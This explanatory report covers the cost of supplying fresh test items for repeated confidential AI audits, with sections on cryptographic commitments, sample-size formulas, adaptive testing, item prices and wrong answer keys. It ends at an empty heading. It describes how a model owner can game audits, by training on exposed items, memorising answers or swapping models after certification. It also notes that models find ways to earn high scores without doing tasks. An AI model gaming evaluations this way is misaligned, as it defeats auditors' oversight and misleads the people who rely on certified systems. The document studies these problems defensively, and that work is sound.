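# What it costs to keep supplying new test items for repeated confidential AI audits, and whether generated items can replace expert-written ones

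## Why do repeated confidential audits need new test items?

In a confidential audit, an outside auditor establishes that an AI model has some property, such as a low enough error rate, without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The auditor does this by giving the model test items. An item is one question or task together with the rule for scoring the answer, and its answer key is the answer or scoring rule recorded as correct. In the usual design, the company under audit sees the items and can train its next model on them, so a second audit needs a new set.

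*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer owns the model and keeps its weights secret. An auditor has to establish that the model decides at least 95% of claims correctly. Denying a claim saves the insurer money, so the insurer has a motive to deploy a model that denies too many and to make that model look accurate during the audit.

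It is rarely practical to have a third party that both sides trust inspect the model, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains. The third party would need access to trade secrets, security good enough to keep them from leaking, and specialist knowledge of how models train, and often no candidate satisfies both sides. Taking the owner's word is worse, because an owner acting in bad faith can make up test results, as *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out, or test one model and then serve customers a cheaper one. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that regulators ask for deep transparency, while data-protection rules and contracts restrict what they can disclose. It also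 cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under test than on the road.

### Fixing the model and proving its score

Cryptographers have two tools for this. One is the commitment. The insurer runs its weights, together with a random string, through a hash function (a procedure that turns any file into a short code) and gives the code to the auditor. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, or feasibly find a second set of weights that produces the same code. This fixes the insurer's model without revealing it, because if the insurer later changes even one weight, the code no longer matches.

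The model used after the audit must also match the one that was audited. In the system that South and colleagues built, a customer who doubts a decision can challenge the owner to prove that the model behind the published code produced it. An insurer that passed with a good model and then deployed a bad one could not provide that proof. A certificate also covers only one set of weights, so an insurer that retrains its model every quarter has a new, unaudited model each time.

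The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "the model inside this commitment gets at most so many of these items wrong". Both sides know the commitment and the items, but only the insurer knows the weights and the random string. To build the proof, the insurer rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications and derives from it evidence that the auditor can check quickly. The check always passes if the insurer ran the calculation honestly, and fails with very high probability if the insurer faked a step or swapped in other weights. In practice, the proof reveals slightly more than whether the statement is true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues and South and colleagues both concede that their systems reveal the model's architecture, though not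 its weights.

Proofs of this kind are slow to make. South and colleagues needed about 3 seconds to prove one answer from a tiny random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and 2,781 seconds to prove one inference by a language model with about 250,000 parameters. Proving 10,000 items one after another would take about eight hours for the forest and most of a year for the language model, although the owner can make many proofs in parallel. Newer systems are faster, but *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a proof still takes far more computation than ordinary inference, and that memory limits which models an owner can prove anything about. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI models in use, rates the technique "Requires R&D" and places frontier-scale proofs orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. Proofs are therefore practical for an insurer's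 claims model if it is a modest set of decision trees, but not for the largest language models.

### Commit, sample, prove

Neither tool controls when the owner sees the items, and an audit with flawless cryptography can still be worthless if the owner sees them too early. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for confidential certification and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable to an owner who manipulates its training data. Several of the nine do not specify when the owner learns the test data, or suggest a public dataset, which the owner could have studied for years. Others require the owner to commit to the model before seeing the items. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the owner commits to the model and the customer commits to the test set. The customer reveals the items only after both have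 put money in escrow. An owner that cannot prove the promised accuracy forfeits its deposit.

Luck and colleagues turn this ordering into a general template, which they call commit-sample-prove. For the insurer it runs as follows.

1. The insurer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws a number of items at random from the kind of claims the model will face, and sends them to the insurer with their answer keys.
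3. The insurer runs the committed model on the items and proves, in zero knowledge, that its error rate on them is within the limit.
4. The auditor checks the proof and passes or fails the model.

The limit in step 3 allows for chance. The auditor cares about the true error rate, the share of all such claims the model would get wrong, but can only measure the error rate on the items drawn. The margin, δ, is the largest gap between the two rates that the auditor tolerates, at a stated probability of being wrong. Suppose the insurer's model is allowed a true error rate of up to 5% and δ is 2 percentage points. The model passes if it gets no more than 7% of the items wrong, and from a pass the auditor can conclude that the true error rate is no more than 9%. With 10,000 items at this margin, Luck and colleagues put the chance of a mistake in either direction below one in a thousand.

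The audit's statistical guarantee holds only if the items are independent of the model and of the data on which the owner trained it. Suppose an insurer's model would get 20% of all claims wrong. If the insurer finalized the model before the auditor drew the items, the model will almost certainly get roughly 20% of a large random batch wrong too. But if the insurer sees the batch first, it can always build a model that stores the right answers to those items and denies every other claim. The proof of that model's perfect score would be valid but useless, because the measured error rate would no longer carry information about the true one.

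Luck and colleagues show that this is a practical danger. In their experiments, a model could pass an audit that demanded 99% accuracy on items its owner already knew, then score only about 30% on new items from the same source. They have formal proofs for decision trees but, by their own description, only preliminary evidence for neural networks, so the 30% figure is not a reliable forecast for large models. The direction of the result, however, hardly depends on the type of model. Some of their attacks also work when the owner knows only a small part of the test set in advance, which is a problem for an auditor who hopes to combine a few new items with many old ones.

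### What the owner keeps

In step 2 of the protocol, the insurer must receive the items and their answer keys, because in this design only the insurer has the weights and can run the model. This does no harm for the model under audit, since the insurer committed to its weights in step 1 and cannot use what it learns from the items to change them.

But the insurer will train another model next quarter or next year, and it will still have the items on its servers. For the second audit they are exposed items, because the insurer has seen them and could have trained on them. If the auditor reuses them, the insurer commits to a model in step 1 already knowing the items it will receive in step 2, which is the insecure order again. The commitment still binds and the proof still checks out, but the test items are no longer independent of the model.

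Drawing items at random from a fixed pool does not remove the need for new ones. Suppose an auditor keeps a pool of 20,000 items and draws 10,000 at random for each audit. Once the insurer has seen the whole pool, it can fit its model to those items, and the model's score on a random half will no longer show how well it does on cases outside the pool. The insurer's own past claims seem like the natural source of realistic items, but they have the same defect from the first audit because the insurer already has them.

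Even honest developers can fit a model to old audit items. Engineers who see which items their model got wrong will want to fix those failures, and doing so ties the next model to the old items, though less severely than fraud does. Statisticians know the same problem from holdout sets, the data that researchers set aside to test a model after training it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that researchers rarely use a holdout set only once. With repeated use, their models can become fitted to the data that was meant to test them.

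Letting the insurer see the items and then verifying that it did not train on them would be much cheaper than finding new ones, but three possible checks all have gaps. The auditor could demand a second zero-knowledge proof, showing that the insurer trained the model correctly on data it had also committed to. Luck and colleagues found that their attack still works, because the insurer can follow the training procedure exactly and cheat in its choice of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, whose own system produces such training proofs, say that it does not protect against manipulated data. The auditor could also test whether the training data looks like an honest sample, but Luck and colleagues constructed training sets that passed the standard tests they tried. They think it unlikely that other statistical tests would do better, though they leave the question open. Finally, the auditor could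 have the insurer prove that none of the old items appears in the training data. That would catch verbatim copies but miss reworded claims with the same facts and the same right answer, which are easy to write.

Keeping the items from the public does not solve the problem either, because the owner of the audited model can still see them. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator might hold benchmarks that never reach the internet, so that nobody trains on the test. This is sensible protection against everyone else, but under their system the owner still runs the model on the inputs. Non-cryptographic audits have the same problem. Luck and colleagues observe that when one company audits another's model, by any method, it typically discloses the test data to the other company without ensuring that the model is finished first.

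Luck and colleagues conclude that secure audits are unlikely if the auditor tests on known public datasets, or reuses test data after the owner has learned a substantial amount of it in an earlier audit. They offer this as strong evidence rather than a proof of impossibility. Because of the "substantial amount" condition, the conclusion about reuse would not apply to designs that hide the items from the owner during the audit. In the common design, however, the audit exposes the items, so the auditor retires them after one audit. Luck and colleagues therefore call for continuous sampling of fresh data, but they do not work out what it would cost, and they leave the comparison with other remedies to future research.

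The cost of supplying items depends on four quantities, and a simple formula connects them:

yearly cost = (items per audit × audits per year × cost per usable item) ÷ uses per item

A usable item is one that has passed review and trial, so its cost includes the work spent on rejected items. Uses per item is the number of audits in which an item can be used before the auditor has to retire it. At 10,000 items per audit, an insurer with a new model every quarter would need 40,000 usable items a year if each were used once, or 20,000 if each could safely be used twice.

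The annual count of audits should include failed ones. An insurer whose model fails has still seen the items and can correct the model's answers to those 10,000 claims. Its second attempt therefore needs a new batch, as does next quarter's model.

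## How many items does one audit use?

The insurer's audit in the previous section used 10,000 items. That number comes from a formula that holds for any model, as long as the items are independent random draws. An auditor who uses the fact that a decent claims model rarely errs can get the same guarantee from about 1,600 items. Revealing the items in batches and stopping early can lower the average number used further, though not for every model.

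### From the margin to the number of items

Luck and colleagues start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For n random items, the chance that the measured error rate misses the true one by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²), where exp(x) means e to the power x. Setting this chance equal to α, the risk the auditor will accept, and solving for n gives the number of items:

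n = ln(2/α) ÷ (2δ²)

Their two settings do keep the bound under one in a thousand, as the last column of this table shows. The exponent is −8 both for 10,000 items with δ = 0.02 and for 40,000 items with δ = 0.01, so the bound is about 0.0007 in each case.

| Margin δ | 5% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 2,944 | 4,223 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
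| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

Halving the margin δ quadruples the number of items an audit needs, while cutting the risk α from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles it. An auditor with a limited stock of items should therefore think much more carefully about δ than about α.

The margin, δ, also counts twice, which is why the insurer's audit allowed a true error rate of 5% but could guarantee only 9%. If the limit on measured errors were also 5%, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would fail about half the time by chance. Luck and colleagues therefore add δ to the limit, which raises it to 7% and sets the threshold, the score a model needs to pass, at 93% correct. But a model with a true error rate of 8.9% then has some chance of measuring just under 7% and passing. The inequality makes a pass very unlikely only when the true rate is above the allowed rate plus 2δ, so a pass can't guarantee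 a rate lower than 9%.

The auditor can move this grey zone but needs more items to shrink it. Passing only models with a measured error rate of 3% or less would guarantee a true rate of at most 5%, but then an insurer could count on passing only if its model's true rate was 1% or less. With the loosest setting in the table, 738 items and a margin of 5 points, the insurer would pass with a measured rate of 10%, and the auditor could conclude only that the true rate is at most 15%. That is three times what the rule allows, so 738 items are a poor basis for this audit.

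### Why an opinion poll needs fewer

These numbers are larger than those in opinion polls, which usually report a margin of 3 points from about 1,000 people. Pollsters use a different formula, n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the expected share of one answer, m is the margin and 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk. With this formula, a margin of ±3 points takes about 1,067 items for a model that is right half the time and about 384 for one that is right 90% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives 2,050 in both cases.

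The difference comes from p(1 − p), which measures how much right and wrong answers vary from item to item. It is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Hoeffding's inequality does not use it. The polling formula does, but it requires a value for p, which the audit is meant to measure. The formula is also an approximation that becomes unreliable when the model makes only a few errors.

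The auditor can avoid both problems by fixing two error rates in advance, say 5% for a model that should pass and 9% for a model that should fail. The chance of a wrong result then comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. With 1,600 items and a limit of 108 errors, a model with a true error rate of 5% fails less than one time in a thousand, and one with a true error rate of 9% passes less than one time in a thousand. Wrong results are even less likely for models with error rates below 5% or above 9%. This is the same guarantee as in the 10,000-item audit, with about a sixth of the items.

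The saving depends on how rarely the model errs. An auditor would still need about 6,000 items to separate a 48% error rate from a 52% one at the same risk. Hoeffding's inequality suits a general proof that must cover every case, which is what Luck and colleagues wanted. But an auditor who pays for every item should not use it to decide how many items an accuracy audit needs.

### Groups, and items that resemble each other

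Fairness audits need more items because they compare groups. Under demographic parity, one of the simplest fairness measures, the insurer's model should approve claims at nearly the same rate for, say, men and women. The audit has to measure both rates, and both measurements can be wrong. Luck and colleagues bound the chance of error by 4·exp(−2·n_min·δ²), where n_min is the number of items in the smaller group. Because the errors in the two rates can add up, a pass guarantees only that the true gap is at most the allowed gap plus 4δ.

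At a margin of 2 points and a 0.1% risk, the smaller group alone needs 10,368 items. If that group files a tenth of all claims, a single random draw would need more than 100,000 claims to include enough of them. Drawing separately from each group reduces the total to about 21,000. The guarantee still allows the gap to exceed the permitted one by up to 8 percentage points. Halving the margin δ would reduce this excess to 4 points, as in the accuracy audit, but would take about 41,500 items per group. These items do not need an answer key, because demographic parity compares only the model's decisions.

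All these calculations assume that the items are independent of one another. Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 claim files and writes five questions about each. A model that misreads a file will probably get several of its five questions wrong, so the 10,000 questions carry less information than 10,000 separate claims would. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

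where m is the number of items per source and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly results on items from the same source go together. If ρ is 0.3, the 10,000 questions are worth about 4,500 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth 2,000, one per file.

Templates can be worse because each one yields so many items. A program that fills 100 templates with 100 different sets of names and amounts also produces 10,000 items. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 920 independent items. The auditor rarely knows ρ in advance, so the safe course is to draw one item per source or to count sources instead of items.

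### Stopping when the evidence is enough

A fixed-size audit uses all its items even when the outcome is obvious early. In sequential testing, the auditor reveals the items in batches and stops as soon as there is enough evidence. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

Suppose the auditor wants to pass a model that is right 90% of the time and fail one that is right 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of error each way. An audit of fixed size needs about 467 items. In Wald's test, the auditor instead keeps a running total. A right answer is slightly more likely from the 90% model than from the 85% model, so it adds ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057. A wrong answer is much more likely from the 85% model, so it subtracts a larger amount, 0.405. The model passes when the total reaches +2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), and fails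 when it reaches −2.94.

One wrong answer cancels about seven right ones. A model that never errs passes after 52 items. On average, a model with 90% accuracy needs about 243 items and one with 85% accuracy needs about 217, roughly half the fixed number of 467. The average rises to about 374 at 87.6% accuracy, where right and wrong answers tend to cancel out. A single unlucky audit can need well over 467 items.

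For the insurer's audit, with true error rates of 5% and 9% and a risk of one in a thousand, the same calculation gives an average of about 600 items for a model that should pass and about 500 for one that should fail, compared with 1,600 for a fixed-size audit. But a model with a true error rate near 6.8% would need about 1,900 on average, more than the fixed-size audit. An owner who wants to do no more work than necessary may well produce such a borderline model. The auditor can cap the number of items, but must then recalculate the risks.

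Sequential testing fits the commit-sample-prove protocol fairly easily, because the insurer cannot change its model between batches. After each batch, the insurer would prove only whether the running total has crossed either limit. Items the auditor never reveals go back into the pool. The auditor still has to hold enough items for a long audit and fail any insurer that quits partway through. Checking only at the end of each batch also adds some items to the averages above.

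The auditor must not calculate an ordinary 5% margin after every batch and stop once the result looks clear, because each extra look adds another chance of a misleading result and raises the real risk above 5%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper language-model evaluation, makes a valid stopping rule a condition of reliable early stopping. It also warns that stopping early may save little when models are close, which is consistent with the borderline case here. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian rule instead of Wald's, updating a probability estimate as results come in to decide during the run whether there is enough data.

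### Choosing the most informative items

Wald's test gives every item the same weight. Adaptive testing, which computerised exams for people have long used, selects items according to how much each is likely to reveal. It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that describe how the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker and on the item. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this version:

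chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model under test, and the other three numbers describe the item. Its difficulty is b. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. The last, c, is the chance that a weak model gets the item right, for example by guessing. An item that is far too easy or far too hard for a model reveals almost nothing about its ability, so the informative items are those the model might well get either right or wrong.

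*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test for a medical benchmark. The tester starts with a random item. After each answer, the tester re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability, stopping after a set number of items. Li and colleagues instead stop when the uncertainty about the model's ability, θ, falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. They also pick at random from the five most informative items so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type.

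Li and colleagues' adaptive system needs only 30 to 89 items per benchmark to estimate ability. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it uses 41 of 5,600 items. But an audit usually has to certify an error rate, which is on a different scale from ability. When Li and colleagues convert their estimates back into accuracy, about 30 adaptive items do roughly as well as 100 random ones. On WinoGrande, another reasoning test, 32 adaptive items miss the full-benchmark accuracy by 5.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for 100 random items. The average miss with 30 adaptive items is 2.3 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on HellaSwag, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 for 100 random items. Adaptive selection therefore saves about 70% of the items, but with so few items neither method comes near the precision of the insurer's audit. These figures are also averages, while δ is a limit that the audit's error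 should almost never exceed.

The method also needs a large record of past answers before it can start. Li and colleagues estimated the difficulty of their items from the answers of more than 3,000 models. An auditor with fresh items has no such record, and *Knowing When to Stop* notes the same problem for new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks. Other models would first have to answer the items in a trial, which adds to the cost of each item. The record also becomes less useful as new models appear. On ARC, a set of science questions, the average error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 points to 4.4 when Li and colleagues tested models released after the ones they had calibrated on. It rose by the same amount for a family of models they had left out of the calibration.

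Adaptive tests have a more basic problem when the model's owner is dishonest. They infer a model's results on skipped items from the results of other models that gave similar answers. An insurer could build a model that handles difficult claims well but wrongly denies one category of easy ones. Few ordinary models behave like that, so an adaptive test may rarely select those easy claims and may miss the problem. A random sample includes them in proportion to how often they occur and doesn't depend on the model resembling any other.

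### A correct ranking is not a certificate

Unlike an audit, much of the published work on shorter evaluations aims to show which model is better, and a small set of items is often enough for that. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut the computation needed for HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. It also describes how another group reduced MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) presents a method that stops testing once the difference between models is clear, which uses 32% fewer items than an adaptive test of fixed length.

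None of this carries over directly to a pass/fail threshold. If every model scored 10 points higher on a short test than on the full one, the ranking would be perfect, but an insurer's model that should fail could pass. Ling and colleagues report that a subset that preserves the overall ranking can still distort the gaps between scores or reverse the order of two models with close scores, and they conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark.

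These savings also apply mostly to running a test, not to writing its items. Before the best 100 items could be picked out of 14,000, someone had to write all 14,000 and usually collect other models' answers to them. A leaderboard can reuse the same 100 for every new model, but an auditor who retires items after one audit has to choose the next 100 from what is left.

Even a test that only ranks systems is harder to shorten when the systems are agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Across the paper's tests, the best selection methods kept the correlation between the short and full rankings at 0.90 or higher. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. They explained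 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test, 65% when the new agents ran on unfamiliar scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory), and 54% when a random fifth of the agents was held out.

Ndzomga argues that this matters little, because flaws in the tasks and the influence of the scaffold make absolute scores misleading anyway. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but an auditor often has to judge a single model against a required minimum, so there is nothing to rank. Ndzomga acknowledges that the method is inappropriate for absolute claims about capability.

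Agent benchmarks are too small for such claims even when every task is used. The largest of the eight in Ndzomga's study has 307 tasks, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 8 points at a 5% risk. Two of them have 50 tasks, for a margin of about 19 points. A margin of 5 points would take 738 separate tasks, more than twice as many as the largest has. Running each task several times does not solve this. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. The 445 attempts show how consistently an agent performs on those tasks but add little about how it would do on others.

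## What does an expert-written item cost?

AI developers and testers have mostly paid experts between $200 and $2,000 per item, and $7,500 for a research-level mathematics problem. An auditor should expect to spend more, because most of these prices cover only what successful writers received and leave out the cost of checking items, trying them out and discarding many of them. Even after this work, well-known sets of expert-written items have turned out to contain many wrong answer keys.

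### From a draft to a usable item

The cost of one usable item is

cost per usable item = (writing + review + trial) ÷ share of items that survive

An expert writes the question and its answer key, and other experts review both. People or models then answer the item in a trial before it counts towards any result, which can reveal that it is ambiguous or has the wrong key. If only half of the drafts pass, the auditor pays for two to get one usable item.

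The best-documented figures come from school testing. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils in mathematics, reading and other subjects. According to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), an expert panel's review of the programme's costs, NAEP spends about $3,700 to write and review an item and about $36,500 to try it out on pupils. It rejects roughly half of its new items at the trial stage. The cost per surviving item is therefore

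- without the trial: $3,700 ÷ 0.5 = $7,400
- with the trial: ($3,700 + $36,500) ÷ 0.5 = $80,400

The $3,700 average covers very different items. Writing and reviewing an item costs $1,000 to $2,500 if pupils select an answer, $1,500 to $3,500 if they write one, and $6,000 to $20,000 if the item belongs to a longer scenario. An insurance claim that a model must approve or deny resembles the cheapest type, and a task for an AI agent resembles the most expensive.

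The $80,400 figure is a poor estimate of what one more item would cost. The National Academies caution that the trial figure probably includes some fixed costs, such as planning and setting up equipment, so NAEP would not save the full amount by dropping an item. Some rejected items are also returned for revision and may survive a later trial. But the formula leaves out overheads. NAEP's contract for item development costs about $16.3 million a year, and the panel could link only about $4.4 million of that to writing and trying out items. The contract also covers work such as translation and administration, but the panel did not understand how this could account for most of the money.

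NAEP is also unusually expensive. The panel estimates that other testing programmes spend between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000 to write, review and try out an item. Few programmes publish their costs, so this range is based on a few figures and the panel members' own experience. The range may not include the cost of rejected items, in which case a rejection rate like NAEP's would double it.

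An AI audit can avoid most of NAEP's trial costs, because a model can answer thousands of items without anyone visiting a school. For the insurer's audit, suppose a claims specialist spends an hour preparing a claim and its answer key, two colleagues spend half an hour each checking it, and all three cost $80 an hour. If the trial adds $5 per item and 80% of items survive, a usable item costs about $206. The 1,600 items in the cheaper of the two fixed-size designs would cost about $330,000. These inputs are assumptions, but they show that items testing routine professional judgement need not cost nearly as much as NAEP's.

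### What AI developers and testers have paid

Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. To attract questions, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the exam's contributors. The prizes total $500,000, or $200 per question across the whole set.

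At least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions earned their writers no prize, though those writers could still gain co-authorship of a prominent paper. An auditor who needs a new secret set every quarter has much less to offer volunteers and would probably have to pay for most of that work.

The $200 figure also excludes the cost of review. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 questions met that standard and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Each received one to three reviews in the first round alone, and about 6,000 became candidates for the final set. A single half-hour review of each of the 13,000 questions, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $650,000, which is more than the whole prize pool and would add $260 to the cost of each published question.

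An accuracy audit could avoid the largest source of rejections here. The organisers discarded questions that models could already answer because they wanted a hard exam. An auditor measuring how often the insurer's model errs also needs easy claims, in the same proportion as customers file them. Rejecting the easy claims would waste money and inflate the measured error rate.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, offered task writers $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a 15-minute task earned $75 and an eight-hour task earned $2,400. METR had paid out more than $100,000 when it stopped taking submissions in November 2024. The payment did not depend on how long the task took to build. A writer might have spent days on the software and scoring rule for a two-hour task, and received nothing if METR rejected it. The rate also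 excludes METR's own work checking submissions.

More recent prices come from the companies that sell tasks for training AI agents. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this business. Several of them put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

The price of a task may not include the simulated software in which the agent works. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like the messaging service Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. If each were used for 200 tasks, the website replica would add $100 to the cost of a task and the Slack replica would add $1,500. But tasks that share a replica, like questions that share a claim file, are not fully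 independent.

An auditor also needs tasks that no model developer has bought. Two founders of companies in this market independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If the usual range is for non-exclusive sales, which Barber and Denain do not specify, an exclusive task would cost $800 to $10,000, and keeping it confidential may cost more than writing it.

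The highest regular price is for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. An unofficial estimate puts the payment at $300 to $1,000 per problem for the first three of its four tiers. For Tier 4, the hardest, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini could not solve.

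Even $7,500 does not cover the full cost. In May 2025, 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley for two days to finish the set and wrote 10 problems that the model could not solve, which works out to six days of a specialist's time per problem. Epoch AI also paid towards their travel and expected everyone to prepare a problem in advance.

This table applies the published prices to an audit of 1,600 items.

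| Type of item | Price per item | 1,600 items | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP, without trial | $7,400 | $11.8 million | Trial and most overheads |
| NAEP, with trial | $80,400 | $129 million | Some overheads, though it includes fixed trial costs |
| Other testing programmes | Hundreds of dollars to under $3,000 | Under $4.8 million | Possibly rejected items |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $200 | $320,000 | Review and unpaid writing |
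| METR, eight-hour task | $2,400 | $3.8 million | METR's checks and rejected submissions |
| Tasks for training agents | $200 to $2,000 | $320,000 to $3.2 million | Exclusive rights and possibly simulated software |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | $7,500 | $12 million | Review, travel and failed attempts |

The totals assume that the price per item stays the same however many the auditor orders. That is plausible for insurance claims but not for research mathematics. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and according to Scientific American, only a small group of people could write them. An auditor who wanted 1,600 would need 32 times as many from the same few people, and probably could not get them at any realistic price.

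For agent tasks, good supervision is harder to find than writers. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling the quality of their work is the main bottleneck. The scoring rule is especially hard to get right, because models find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Another interviewee asked how a company can be sure its contractors are not using language models to write the tasks.

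### Wrong answer keys

Specialists wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other mathematicians reviewed every one. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate they considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

The true error rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12. Some of these errors may have been less serious than those the 2024 reviewers counted, so the 42% is not strictly comparable with their figure. But a gap this large suggests that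 the second reviewers, like the first, missed most of the errors.

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had little chance to find errors, because the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers relied instead on public feedback after release. The public set shrank from 3,000 questions in January 2025 to 2,500 a year later, which raised the prize money per remaining question from $167 to $200.

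In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues repaired another 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not settle whether they were valid. In one chemistry question, the writer had used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy the conditions.

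Some of the 1,143 repairs fixed only the explanation, so they don't affect a test score. The models' results give a rough idea of how many do. On questions without images, most models gained 30 to 40 percentage points where the wording or answer had changed, and 7 to 10 points overall. For five of the seven models with detailed results, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed roughly the same, about a quarter of these questions had a fault that could affect the score.

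These gains warrant some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested, and they used models' answers to help find faulty questions. This could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts decided every case, and competitors' models gained about as much as Alibaba's.

### What a wrong key does to an audit

Errors on this scale would ruin the insurer's audit. Let e be the model's true error rate and k the share of wrong answer keys. When the only possible answers are "approve" and "deny", a correct decision counts as an error if the key is wrong, and a wrong decision counts as correct. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

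measured error rate = e(1 − k) + (1 − e)k

A model with a true error rate of 5% should pass. But if 5% of the keys are wrong, its measured error rate will be about 9.5%, well above the 7% limit, and the honest insurer will fail because of the auditor's mistakes. Even if just 2.2% of the keys are wrong, the expected measured rate reaches 7%, which uses up the entire margin, δ. A larger sample does not help, because the additional items have the same proportion of wrong keys.

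Errors that the auditor's experts share with the model are more dangerous. If both wrongly deny the same kind of claim, the model's mistake matches the answer key, and a model that should fail can pass. This is quite possible if the experts trained at insurers that wrongly deny such claims.

The auditor could estimate k by rechecking a random sample of the keys, but a small sample is not precise enough, so the auditor has to recheck most or all of them. If 5% of the keys are wrong, rechecking 200 of the 1,600 would leave an uncertainty of about ±3 points, more than the 2-point margin in the insurer's audit.

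Having two experts decide each claim independently works much better. If each expert gets 5% of claims wrong, both will be wrong on 0.25% of claims, and they will disagree on 9.5%. If a third expert with the same error rate settles the disagreements, about 0.7% of the final keys will be wrong. This roughly doubles the cost of producing the key, because each claim takes an average of 2.1 decisions instead of one. The benefit is smaller if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

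Dropping every claim on which the first two experts disagree would be cheaper, but those claims are likely to be the difficult ones. Without them, the items are no longer a random sample of the claims the model will face, and its measured error rate will be too low. Similarly, removing the uncertain questions from Humanity's Last Exam makes the exam cleaner, but it then no longer measures how models do on that kind of question.

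Independent checking costs far more when each item is hard. An expert can decide many insurance claims in half an hour each. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who only reads the writer's solution needs less time but can easily make the same mistake as the writer. Solving the problem from scratch is safer and costs about as much as paying a professional to do the original task. At METR's rate of $300 an hour, one independent solution to a four-hour problem would add $1,200 to the cost of the item.

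### Corrections that come too late

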